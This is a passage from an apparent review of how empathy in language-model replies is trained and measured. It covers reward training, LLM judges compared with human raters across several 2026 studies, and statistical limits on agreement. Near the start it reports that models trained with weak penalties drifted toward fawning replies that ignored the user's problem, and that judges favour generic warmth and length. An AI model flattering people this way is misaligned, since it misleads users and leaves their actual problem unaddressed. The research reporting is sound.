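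The qualities a reward measures also seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues left out the score for understanding, the overall score fell from 66.6 to 62.3. Leaving out the score for expression lowered it by only 0.4 points. They also tested an older method that takes its reward from RoBERTa classifiers, the type of model behind the EPITOME scores. It raised warmth from 10.4 to 11.2 out of 20, but the overall score fell from 60.1 to 59.7.

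Without the penalty for flattery and repetition, warmth rose further but the overall score fell to 64.9. With a weak penalty or none, the model drifted towards fawning replies that didn't address the problem. An LLM judge made all these assessments, and such judges can favour generic warmth, which makes the drop in the overall score more notable.

Length may explain some of the human preference for PERM's replies. The paper prints two pairs of replies, and PERM's is longer in both (156 words to 63, and 100 to 80). Training penalised length only beyond 768 tokens, far longer than either of these PERM replies.

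*LLUMI* (2026) fits the same pattern of large gains over weak replies and small ones over good replies. It used DPO with feedback from online communities to train a model that helps people write supportive messages. People rated 1,680 query-reply pairs, with replies from the community, GPT and the trained model. The paper reports a substantial improvement in perceived support, presumably over the community's replies. After the first round of training, the model differed significantly from GPT only in readability (by 3%) and in how useful its advice was as a guide to action (by 9%). After a second round, which used the human ratings, only the readability difference was significant. Matching GPT is an achievement for a smaller model, but it doesn't show that further training would make people prefer it.

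### Rewarding variety

If training makes a model do more of what it already does, one remedy is to reward it for doing something else. Zhan and colleagues tried this with two small Qwen3 models, adding rewards for variety to those from a reward model trained on over 36,000 preference pairs from counselling. The table shows the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose empathy an LLM judge scored from 1 to 5.

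| Training | Empathy | Words | Tactics per reply | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 70 | 4.5 | 0.51 |
| Quality reward | 4.42 | 199 | 6.4 | 0.65 |
| Quality and many tactics per reply | 3.56 | 241 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| Quality and change from the previous turn | 4.54 | 171 | 5.0 | 0.51 |

The quality reward raised the empathy score but nearly tripled the length of the replies and made them more repetitive. Rewarding many tactics per reply backfired because the model used almost all ten every time. Its score for talking about itself also rose from 1.07 to 3.60, probably because self-disclosure is one of the tactics. Rewarding a change from the previous turn worked best. It only returned this model's stickiness to its original level, but it reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's from 0.57 to 0.42.

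Human raters did not compare these replies. Each test gave the model the recorded conversation up to the reply it had to write, so it never had to continue from its own earlier replies. Zhan and colleagues put off a live test because it would require people to share distressing experiences with an AI, and they want safeguards such as access to human support in place first.

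## Language models as judges: HEART and Lend an Ear

LLM judges supplied the reward in PERM and the empathy scores in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. To test whether such judges prefer the same replies as people, researchers need both to judge the same replies. Qian and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-4, whose empathy judgements had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.485 with human ones. Studies from 2026 report correlations from 0.85 down to slightly below zero, partly because their comparisons differ so much in difficulty.

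### How a pairwise judge works

For each comparison, the judge receives one prompt containing the conversation, two candidate replies labelled A and B, a question, and a rule about the form of the answer. In the Lend an Ear study, GPT-4o instead read two whole conversations between a "Seeker" and a "Supporter". It was asked "Which conversation would make the Seeker feel more heard and understood?" and had to answer with only the letter A or B. A program then checks whether people chose the same letter.

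Researchers can vary this design by giving the judge a rubric or only a question, showing it a few comparisons that people have already decided, or taking a majority vote among several models. They can also allow ties, so that the judge doesn't have to name a winner when the two replies are equally good. Most researchers shuffle the order of the replies so that a judge that tends to choose A doesn't favour one system.

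Thousands of such choices can produce a ranking through Elo ratings, which come from chess. In Lend an Ear, every conversation starts at 1,000 points. If A has R_A points and B has R_B, the expected result for A is:

expected = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After each choice, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − expected), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If both have 1,000 points, the winner gains 16. A conversation with 1,200 points gains 8 if it beats one with 1,000, but loses 24 if it is beaten. The related Bradley–Terry model estimates the strengths that best explain all the choices together, instead of updating ratings after each choice.

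### HEART: people without a rubric, judges with one

*HEART* (2026) compares 16 language models with human writers on 300 emotional-support dialogues. Of these, 280 come from ESConv, each cut off after a message in which the seeker shows distress or asks for help. Every model and three people then wrote the next reply, in one to three sentences. In the other 20 dialogues, which are adversarial, a language model rewrote the seeker's messages to make them hostile, either from the start or increasingly as the conversation goes on.

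Human raters had to choose the message that continued the conversation in the most natural and empathic way. They received no rubric and could apparently call a tie. The LLM judges received a rubric with five parts: whether the reply sounds like a thoughtful person, validates the seeker's feelings, picks up the details of the situation, moves the conversation forward, and stays within the supporter's role. They had to name a winner and grade its margin from one to five plus signs. No judge assessed replies from its own model family.

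| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judges with people, all 1,125 comparisons | 78.7% |
| Judges with people, adversarial dialogues | 76% |
| Judges with people, ambiguous cases | 61.3% |
| People with one another | 79.5% |
| Judges with one another | 85.9% |

The judges seem to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but the two rates may not be comparable. According to the paper's methods, the judges' majority verdict was compared with the majority of five people, which is easier to predict than one person's choice. Ignoring ties, if two people agree 79.5% of the time, one person would match the majority of the others between 80% and 87% of the time. The rate would be 87% if all comparisons are equally hard, and 80% if people are unanimous on some and evenly split on the rest. The judges may therefore match the majority up to eight points less often than a typical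 rater would.

As with ER-EDF's metrics, part of the 78.7% could come from recognising the stronger system. The judges preferred GPT-5's reply in 85.9% of its comparisons, but the reply recorded in ESConv in only 11.2%. With win rates this far apart, a rule that always picks the system with the higher win rate would match the judges' own choices about 75% of the time, if every pair of systems were compared equally often. People's preferences may have been less lopsided, so the rule might match them less often.

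The recorded replies ranked last of 18 entries, behind every model and the best of the newly written human replies. Researchers use these recorded replies as the references for BLEU and BERTScore when they test a chatbot on ESConv.

In the ambiguous cases, the five raters had no clear consensus and the judges' verdicts on the five parts of the rubric were mixed. Low agreement between judges and raters is expected in these cases, since a three-to-two vote could easily have gone the other way. When the judges differed from people, they tended to favour warm replies that would suit almost anyone, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." The researchers suspect that the judges weighted the parts of the rubric more evenly, while people cared most about whether a reply picked up on the details and offered a next step. The EPITOME classifiers similarly overrate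 stock condolences.

The adversarial dialogues show little about the judges. If the 1,125 comparisons were spread evenly over the dialogues, only 75 were adversarial, so the 76% figure has a margin of error of about ten points. In these dialogues, human writers more often pointed out the tension or set a boundary, while the models kept reassuring people who had just rejected reassurance.

*HEART* also compared the reasons that people and judges gave. When both chose the same reply, their reasons matched on 68% of the themes, where a match means that both mentioned a theme (such as "names the feeling") or both left it out. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if people and judges each mentioned a theme at random in 20% of their explanations, they would also match 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²), mostly by both leaving it out.

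The paper is inconsistent on several details. It gives the number of raters as 15 in one place and eight in another. According to the main text, the raters worked without the rubric, but a diagram shows them using it. Gemini is listed as a judge in the results but not in the methods. Some of the researchers also work for Hippocratic AI, whose own model, Polaris 4.0, came second in the ranking. None of this makes the agreement figures wrong, but a replication by another group would be useful.

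### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

The judges agreed with one another more often than with people. This agreement doesn't show that they are reliable, because three programs that always choose the longer reply would agree 100% of the time, however bad their choices were.

HEART's figures suggest that its judges often differ from people on the same comparisons. Suppose each judge matches the human choice 78.7% of the time and there are no ties. If the judges differed from people independently, two of them would agree with each other in 0.787² + 0.213² = 66% of comparisons, but they actually agreed in 85.9%. In the other 14.1%, exactly one of the two differs from people, so each judge differs alone in about 7% of comparisons. Since each judge differs from people in 21.3% of comparisons, both must differ together in about 14%. When one judge differs from the human choice, a second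 therefore does too about two-thirds of the time, compared with 21% if they were independent.

One possible reason is that the models learned similar habits from similar training, such as rating generic warmth highly. Another is that the human verdict in those cases is close to random, and the models are picking the reply that a larger group of people would also have picked. Agreement among the models is consistent with both explanations, but more human ratings of the disputed pairs could distinguish between them.

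A majority vote among several judges also corrects few mistakes if the judges usually make the same ones. If their mistakes were independent, three judges that are each right 78.7% of the time would be right 88% of the time by such a vote.

### Lend an Ear: agreement rises with the gap

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, used a language model judge to score people rather than chatbots. On their website, Lend an Ear, GPT-4o plays someone in trouble, such as a woman who has just lost her job or a man whose father died last week, and the visitor tries to comfort them. They collected 2,904 conversations from 968 participants, some of whom received coaching between conversations.

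GPT-4o was also the judge. It rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on three helpful behaviours (encouraging the person to say more, validating emotions and demonstrating understanding) and three unhelpful ones (giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions). Subtracting the unhelpful total from the helpful total gives a score between −12 and 12. Separately, GPT-4o made 50,000 pairwise choices, which the researchers converted to Elo ratings.

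The human comparison used 150 conversations, three from each tenth of the Elo ranking in each of five scenarios. Without training or examples, 150 people each saw ten pairs from the same scenario and chose the conversation that would make someone sharing a trouble feel more heard. A ranking based on these 1,500 choices had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the Elo ratings and 0.75 with the scores. The Elo ratings may have matched people's choices better because they came from almost the same question, while the scores follow a theory of what makes support good.

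The next table shows how often people chose the conversation with the higher score. The last two columns come from the paper's logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to all the choices and allows for differences between scenarios.

| Gap in the judge's scores | Observed, all scenarios | Fitted, job loss | Fitted, father's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 51% | 62% |
| 5 points | 73% | 65% | 74% |
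| 10 points | 93% | 79% | 86% |

A one-point lead barely predicted people's preferences, while a ten-point lead usually predicted them correctly. Chance may have raised the observed 93% somewhat, since the fitted curves are lower at that gap in every scenario. Agreement was also significantly higher for conversations about a parent's illness or death than for those about losing a job. Perhaps people share clearer expectations about how to speak to the bereaved.

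This pattern is evidence that the judge's scores are related to what people value, since a larger gap would not otherwise have brought more agreement. By contrast, the size of a metric's margin in ER-EDF was only weakly related to people's choices.

Length doesn't seem to explain the scores either. Coaching by GPT-4o raised them by about 2.9 points on average, but the coached participants' conversations stayed about as long as before (202 words before coaching and 207 after for family troubles, 195 and 203 for work troubles). The judge may have given extra credit for the habits the coach taught, because both were GPT-4o and followed the same framework. The human choices partly check for this, since the people who made them knew nothing about the framework.

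### What a wide range does to a correlation

The rank correlation of 0.85 applies to conversations that differ greatly. One participant replied to a woman whose mother had just been diagnosed with cancer, "my mom was diagnosed with cancer last year". After coaching, the same participant asked a grieving son, "what is your fondest memory of him?" Almost any judge would rank these two conversations correctly, and easy pairs like this raise the correlation.

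By taking three conversations from each tenth of the ranking, Kumar and colleagues reproduced the spread of the whole collection and did not exaggerate it. But the collection itself was wide. Before any coaching, scores ran from −11 to 12, with a standard deviation of 4.1. A standard formula estimates how a correlation r shrinks in a narrower group:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is the narrower group's standard deviation divided by the full group's. The formula assumes that a one-point difference means the same thing, and that people's choices are equally noisy, across the whole scale.

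The study contains a suitable narrower group. The researchers had four language models play the supporter and scored 100 conversations from each.

| Supporter | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.57 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.27 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.49 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.58 | 0.82 |

For Claude Opus 4.8, u is 0.82 / 4.1 = 0.2, which would lower the correlation between the scores and human preference from 0.75 to about 0.22 with the same judge. If the scores are normally distributed, two randomly chosen conversations by uncoached participants differ by about 4.6 points on average, while two by Claude Opus 4.8 differ by about 0.9. Even when two conversations were one point apart, people were no more likely to choose the higher-scored one than the other.

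The three best models also score within 0.31 points of each other and close to the maximum of 12, so people would probably not confirm the ranking these scores give. Readers could still notice clear differences between the models that the six behaviours don't cover. People did not compare any of these conversations, so the 0.22 remains a prediction.

The number of human choices per conversation also favours a high correlation. Each conversation appeared in about 20 choices, and averaging over them removes much of the noise in a single one. The judge's ranking can therefore match the human ranking closely even when the judge is right on only 65% or 75% of individual pairs.

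### Close pairs and easy pairs in one test

Lend an Ear identified its close pairs from the judge's own scores, while *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) constructed them. GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and a non-empathetic answer to each question, matched in length and content, and a smaller model wrote a short neutral one. The evaluators compared the empathetic answer with each of the other two.

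The researchers tested two general-purpose judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four evaluators of their own. They trained these evaluators, starting from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on about 45,000 texts with human empathy ratings, including dialogues and reactions to news stories. One sorts a text into five levels of empathy, and the others predict a score directly. Two of them are also trained to rank more empathetic versions of a text above less empathetic ones. A seventh measure, the SocioT warmth score, uses word probabilities from the old model GPT-2 to estimate how warm a text sounds.

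"Everyday" questions in the table are about ordinary problems, while "factual" questions have a correct answer.

| Evaluator | Matched pairs, everyday | Matched pairs, factual | Empathetic or short neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 71.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.5% | 70.0% | 99.7% |
| Trained, five levels | 53.5% | 75.0% | 90.7% |
| Trained, score | 53.5% | 68.0% | 97.0% |
| Trained, score and ranking | 51.5% | 72.0% | 97.7% |
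| The same with rescaled ratings | 50.0% | 65.0% | 85.3% |
| Warmth score | 43.0% | 66.0% | 11.7% |

On the easy pairs, both general judges and two of the trained evaluators agree with people at least 97% of the time. On the matched pairs, overall agreement is between 51% and 61% for all seven. The five-level classifier scores highest there, one point above Gemini, but judging from the percentages, the test probably had only about 300 pairs, too few for that difference to be meaningful.

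The study counts near-ties in the human ratings as disagreements, so the figures of about 50% don't imply guessing. If people rated the two answers almost equally in 30% of the pairs, even a perfect evaluator could reach only 70%. The study also inferred human preferences by comparing the median ratings of three to five people per answer, none of whom saw two answers side by side. With so few raters, one stricter or more generous person can reverse the order of a close pair.

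The difference between the two answers can be small. In one everyday question, someone has packed all the kitchen utensils before a move and has no fork for a takeaway meal. The empathetic answer begins by saying how frustrating this is, and the "non-empathetic" one begins, "These things happen to everyone", which some readers would find kind. All the evaluators may well have chosen the answer GPT-4o wrote to be empathetic, while the raters didn't always prefer it. If so, the similar results in the first column reflect the test pairs more than any weakness the evaluators share.

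The warmth score's 11.7% is simpler to explain because the measure evidently gives short texts higher scores. It therefore nearly always picks the short neutral answer over the empathetic one. In a small experiment with made-up replies, "OK." scored 0.153, while a long, caring message scored 0.091. When the two answers are equally long, this bias has less effect and overall agreement rises to 51%.

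The trained evaluators also show the effect of a wide range. The best two had a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with human ratings on held-out texts, but they agreed with people on only 58% and 61% of the matched pairs. The held-out texts came from several datasets whose raters had different habits, so an evaluator could do well partly by recognising which kind of text it was reading, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

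The study then used its evaluators to compare three language models before and after further training. In 17 of 18 comparisons (three models, each scored by six evaluators), the version trained on warm replies scored highest. No human ratings of these replies confirm the result, and evaluators that all respond to warm wording would produce the same pattern.

### A jury for English and Ukrainian

Judges can also miss differences that are obvious to a native speaker. In *SPLIT*, Chorna (2026) had three models answer 500 messages in English and in Ukrainian. GPT-4o wrote the messages as if from people affected by the war in Ukraine, on the themes of stress, panic, loneliness, displacement and tension. A jury of GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored every reply from 1 to 5 on empathy, naturalness and cultural grounding, which means taking account of the user's language and background.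 A native Ukrainian speaker with excellent English scored 300 of the 3,000 replies.

The jury's average score had a Pearson correlation with the human score of 0.20 for empathy, 0.15 for naturalness and −0.10 for cultural grounding. The correlation for cultural grounding doesn't differ significantly from zero. The jury's scores were also higher than the human scores, by 0.28 points for empathy and 0.51 for naturalness.

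For cultural grounding, the jury and the human rater moved in opposite directions on two of the three models:

| Model | Human, English | Human, Ukrainian | Jury, English | Jury, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.54 | 3.74 | 2.77 | 3.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.70 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.26 | 2.16 | 2.74 | 3.31 |

The jury gave all three models higher scores in Ukrainian, perhaps because it treated the use of Ukrainian as a sign of cultural awareness. The human rater marked Gemini and Llama down by more than a point. Chorna found that these two often used clichés, stiff or overly formal phrases, and expressions that sounded translated. The jury apparently rewarded correct grammar and politeness, but a reply with both can still sound wrong to someone in distress.

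For empathy, the jury and the human rater agree more closely on averages than the correlation of 0.20 suggests. They put 13 of the 15 pairs formed by the six combinations of model and language in the same order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.73. But the jury's averages range only from 3.38 to 3.62, while the human averages range from 2.58 to 3.70. The jury detected which models became worse in Ukrainian, but scored a serious decline as a trivial one. For cultural grounding, tau is −0.07, so even the averages show almost no agreement in ranking.

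These results depend on one person's ratings. A second native speaker might have disagreed with many of the scores, and noise in the human ratings lowers any correlation with them. If only 30% of the variation in the rater's empathy scores reflected opinions that other Ukrainian speakers share, correcting for the rest would raise the correlation from 0.20 to about 0.36, still below Qian and colleagues' 0.485. The study also used ratings of single replies rather than pairwise choices, so its figures aren't directly comparable to HEART's.

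### Doctors' replies and the missing tie

In medicine, human judgements of empathy were also unstable. *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (2024) used 491 messages from men with prostate cancer to their doctors at the Mayo Clinic. ChatGPT wrote an alternative to each doctor's reply, and a Llama model called EMRank judged which of the two was more empathetic. The researchers used Llama because they didn't want ChatGPT to assess its own work.

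EMRank combines three versions of the judge by majority vote. The first gets only instructions, the second gets one comparison that a patient has already decided, and the third gets three. In one example, a patient still can't urinate without a catheter six days after surgery. The doctor writes that this is normal, gives the average recovery time and asks to hear from him in about a week. ChatGPT's reply warns that there may be an underlying problem and proposes an appointment. The patient chose ChatGPT's reply because it recognised the concern and suggested a plan. Another patient might have found the doctor's reply more comforting, since it answers the question and removes the worry. A judge that learns from such examples therefore learns the preferences of the particular people who supplied them.

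Three patients then judged 70 pairs. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was −0.15, so they agreed less often than chance would predict. If they chose the doctor and ChatGPT equally often overall, they were unanimous on about 14% of the pairs, compared with 25% for coin tosses. The researchers used the majority of the three as the standard for EMRank. When most majorities are two to one, replacing one patient could reverse many of the verdicts, and a judge's agreement with those verdicts shows little about its quality.

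Length may have influenced the patients as well. The researchers asked ChatGPT for at most 100 words after its first attempts were much longer than the doctors' replies. Its replies still averaged 104 words, compared with 78 for the doctors.

*From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes EMRank's agreement with people as moderate and its reliability as limited. It attributes this partly to EMRank having to choose one reply even when both are equally empathetic. The paper introduces a version with a third answer, "Both responses are equally empathetic", and reports that this version matches human judgements better.

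A hypothetical example shows how such a gain can arise. Suppose people call 30 of 100 pairs equal, and a judge picks the right reply in 60 of the other 70. Without a tie option, it agrees with people 60% of the time. With one, suppose it correctly calls 15 of the equal pairs ties but also wrongly calls ties in five pairs it previously got right. Agreement rises to 70%, even though the judge now picks the more empathetic reply in only 55 pairs.

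The option to declare a tie matters particularly for Luo and colleagues because their model edits the doctor's own text instead of writing a new reply. It makes the text warmer, sometimes with instructions to change as little as possible. Many of the resulting pairs differ by a sentence or less, and a judge that had to name a winner would report an improvement or a decline where a patient might see no difference.

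## When the human rating is the weaker measure: a coaching chatbot and expert raters

In most of the studies so far, researchers treated human judgements as the standard and measured how closely a metric matched them. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead trusted a language model's judgement over that of their coaching chatbots' users. The users often failed to notice which version was empathetic, while the language model correctly identified it.

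### Three coaches on WhatsApp

The chatbots ran on GPT-4o and encouraged inactive people to exercise more. After a first consultation, each chatbot checked in every 48 hours. It asked how the user had been, whether they had done the planned activity and how they had felt doing it. It also offered stressed users a short relaxation exercise.

The three versions followed the same plan and differed in how they responded. The researchers told the non-empathetic version not to express empathy. They told the standard version to be empathetic but left GPT-4o to determine how. The empathetic version also had a module that looked for openings for empathy, such as "I could have done better". The module then picked a kind of response based on how often health professionals had used each kind in an earlier study.

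The version changed every week for six weeks, in one of three orders, so a user who stayed to the end used each version twice. After each conversation, users reported their steps and rated from 1 to 5 their intention to follow the advice, their confidence that they could follow it (self-efficacy), and its usefulness. Once a week they also rated the chatbot on qualities such as "reliable" and "empathetic". Of the 33 people who started, 13 provided enough data for the main analysis.

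| Average | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "empathetic" (weekly) | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Intention to follow advice | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Self-efficacy | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Some users rated the non-empathetic version as the most empathetic, although the researchers thought the difference was obvious. Users' average ratings still put the three versions in the intended order. The averages are consistent with only 23 to 29 weekly forms per version, and each empathy rating has a margin of error of 0.7 to 0.9 points. With so few forms, the study could easily miss a real difference of 0.34 points, so it doesn't show that users as a group couldn't tell the versions apart.

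Li and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 237 conversations (76 with the non-empathetic version, 80 with the standard one and 81 with the empathetic one) on the three EPITOME mechanisms. The non-empathetic version scored significantly lower on all three. The other two did not differ significantly, so the scores don't show that the clinical module added much to GPT-4o's usual warmth. Gemini also had an advantage over the users because it scored about three times as many items and worked from the text of each conversation, while the users summed up a week from memory.

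### Whether users benefited from empathy they missed

Li and colleagues conclude that empathy helped users who did not consciously notice it. They base this on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people who don't think hard about a message can still respond to cues such as a warm tone. They also warn that users' ratings of empathy may underestimate its effects.

Their evidence includes how ratings changed over time. The daily change in both intention and self-efficacy was 0.011 points higher with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one (p = 0.031 and 0.047), which would add up to almost half a point over six weeks. The paper reports that intention fell by 0.09 points a day with the non-empathetic version, but that would be almost four points over six weeks, and average intention stayed above 4. The true figure is probably 0.009. In that case,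 intention stayed about level with the empathetic version, and the difference comes from the decline with the non-empathetic one. Within single weeks, self-efficacy rose by 0.17 points with both versions.

Step counts rose by about 69 steps for each day in the study, whichever version of the chatbot people used. Li and colleagues suggest that users walked more because they knew the chatbot would ask about it, which all three versions did.

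The researchers also correlated Gemini's scores with the users' ratings after each conversation. Emotional reactions had rank correlations of 0.25 with usefulness, 0.16 with intention and 0.14 with self-efficacy, and interpretations had a correlation of 0.14 with usefulness. These are four of nine possible correlations, and only the 0.25 would remain significant after correction for nine tests. The reported p-values are also consistent with a test that treats all 237 conversations as independent, although many came from the same few people. Someone who generally gives high ratings and chats in a way that invites warmth could produce a correlation without benefiting from the warmth.

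The link with self-efficacy has a likely explanation other than unnoticed empathy. A user who reports a successful walk gives the chatbot a reason to offer praise, and probably also feels confident about the next walk. The comparison between versions avoids this problem because the researchers decided which version people got. The empathetic version scored higher on emotional reactions than the non-empathetic one, but its average usefulness was slightly lower. The positive correlation therefore probably comes from differences between people or between conversations, not from the added empathy.

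The last piece of evidence comes from the dropouts, half of whom had last used the non-empathetic version, a third the standard version and a sixth the empathetic version. If these shares refer to the 18 people who did not finish, the numbers are nine, six and three, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four.

The study thus leaves open whether unnoticed empathy helps. Gemini and the users could also both be right, because they rated different things. Gemini measured expressed empathy, and its scores confirm that the researchers changed the chatbot's wording as intended. The users reported perceived empathy, which depends on what they wanted from a coach. Most of the 106 people who filled in the sign-up survey leaned towards a direct coach over an empathetic one. One participant said in an interview that they "did not really care about it being empathetic".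 Another liked the empathetic version in calm weeks but found its reflective questions overwhelming when stressed. EPITOME would give credit for such questions in either week. On this reading, researchers need to explain the users' experience, and a score for wording may be part of the explanation.

### Experts, crowdworkers and language models on the same conversations

Li and colleagues had a reason to trust Gemini, since they took their prompt from a 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues, which found that language models match experts better than crowdworkers do. That study used 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, and rated each conversation with its dataset's own framework. The frameworks have 21 components in total, such as "validated emotions" and "practical advice".

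The experts were three of the researchers, two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar trained by one of them. The crowd ratings mostly came from the original datasets. The main analysis used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model. The study measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of 1 and 5 count 16 times as much as ratings of 1 and 2.

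The table shows the median over all 21 components and the results for some of them. The first column of figures gives the median of the three pairs of experts. The other two compare Gemini and the crowd with the median expert rating.

| Component | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 (median) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
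| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Empathy (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agree most on things they can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agree much less on whether a reply shows understanding, which is a large part of what most people mean by empathy. Even ratings from professors of communication therefore don't provide a firm standard for a metric of understanding to match.

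Gemini's 0.60 doesn't mean that it is more reliable than an expert, because the median of three ratings is steadier than any single rating and so easier to match. On interpretations, the three pairs of experts had kappas of 0.26, 0.29 and 0.62, and Gemini reached 0.59 partly because the median limits the effect of one expert's unusual ratings. Gemini's prompt also contained the researchers' own account of good empathic communication and three examples scored by experts. Most crowdworkers had no such guidance, so some of Gemini's lead over them may come from better instructions. Gemini was also poor at recognising dismissive replies, which are among the most important to catch.

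Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 components. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive, while four crowdworkers put it under four different components. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions.

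### Why expert agreement is the benchmark

Researchers who test an LLM judge usually treat the median expert rating as the truth and calculate an F1 score against it. Kumar and colleagues object that this hides how much the experts disagree, and that the result depends heavily on the rating scale. Experts average an F1 of 63.9 on EPITOME's three-point scale but only 32.0 on a seven-point scale, where a 5 instead of a 6 counts as entirely wrong. Converting the ratings to yes or no doesn't solve the problem, because the F1 between one expert and the crowd for the component "accepted" ranges from 45 to 95 depending on the cutoff.

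They therefore compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. If the experts agree and the judge doesn't, the judge is probably at fault. If the experts disagree too, the question needs a clearer definition before the disagreement can be attributed to the judge. Gemini's reliability rose and fell with the experts' across the 21 components (a correlation of 0.67), while the crowd's hardly did (0.17).

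This benchmark shows whether people can apply a framework consistently, not whether the recipient felt understood. One of the datasets contains ratings from the recipients themselves, the people who had shared their problems. The crowd raters were less reliable than the experts, but on six components their ratings matched the recipients' more closely, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11 for the experts.

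Kumar and colleagues warn that this match may be superficial, because recipients and crowdworkers may both have been too polite to give low scores. Generous scoring by both groups would not alone produce a kappa of 0.33, since kappa corrects for chance agreement. But weighted kappa also falls when one group scores lower on average than the other, so the experts' strict scoring may have lowered their agreement with recipients even where both ranked the replies the same way. A rank correlation ignores differences in average score, so it would show whether the experts or the crowdworkers ranked the replies more like the recipients did.

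### How noisy labels cap agreement

When human ratings contain random errors, even a perfect metric can't match them completely. Suppose each pair of replies has one that most people would choose, and each rater independently picks it 80% of the time. Two raters then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, while a metric that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a single rater in 80%.

If the metric is right in a share m of pairs, the human verdict is right in a share h, and their errors are independent, then:

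agreement = m × h + (1 − m) × (1 − h)

The second term covers pairs where both are wrong and so agree by accident. Taking a majority vote among several raters makes the human verdict more accurate and raises the cap.

| Metric is right in | Agreement with one rater | With the majority of three | With the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% of pairs | 74% | 82% | 85% |
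| 70% of pairs | 62% | 66% | 68% |

With a single rater per pair, a 20-point difference between two metrics shrinks to 12 points. A metric can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other (74% against 68% in this example) and still be wrong on one pair in ten. Real raters can be more consistent than those in the example. In *HEART*, people agreed with each other in 79.5% of comparisons.

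Correlations have a similar limit. If two raters' scores correlate at r and their errors are random, a perfect metric correlates with one rater's scores at √r, and with the average of n raters' scores at:

√(n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

In Lee and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 and Blender, agreement among the three annotators was 0.26. If we treat that figure as the correlation between two annotators, a perfect metric would correlate at 0.51 with one annotator and at 0.72 with the average of all three. A metric that correlated at 0.4 with the average would therefore achieve more than half of the possible maximum, though it would look mediocre against a maximum of 1.

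Adding raters averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for longer replies.

### Whose preference it is

Some disagreement between raters arises because people want different replies, not because anyone has made an error. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) analysed more than 1,300 pairwise judgements of language models' advice on personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when you have little yourself. The roughly 200 raters had filled in a questionnaire about their own empathy, and the researchers split them at the median into high and low scorers.

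Llama 3 70B ranked fifth of nine models among all raters, but raters with high empathy scores ranked it first or second. Raters with low scores ranked Qwen1.5-110B first or second. Raters described Llama as emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations and Qwen in 58%. Yet Llama used the fewest emotional words of any model, according to the word-counting program LIWC. A metric based on emotional vocabulary would have ranked Llama last, and would have disagreed most with the raters who had high empathy scores.

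The differences between countries are much less certain. Qwen's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American raters, but only 26 raters were American. If all raters judged the same number of pairs, the Americans supplied about 160 judgements, or 20 for each model compared with the reference model. A win rate based on 20 judgements has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, enough to reorder most of the list. Wang and colleagues partly attribute the difference to greater empathy among the British raters, but the Americans have the higher scores in their table.

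If such differences are real, a metric's agreement with human raters depends on who is on the panel. Suppose high scorers choose reply A over reply B 65% of the time, and low scorers choose it 35% of the time. A panel with equal numbers of both would split 50–50, while a panel with 70% high scorers would prefer A by 56% to 44%, even though the metric and the replies are the same.

### What raters believe about the author

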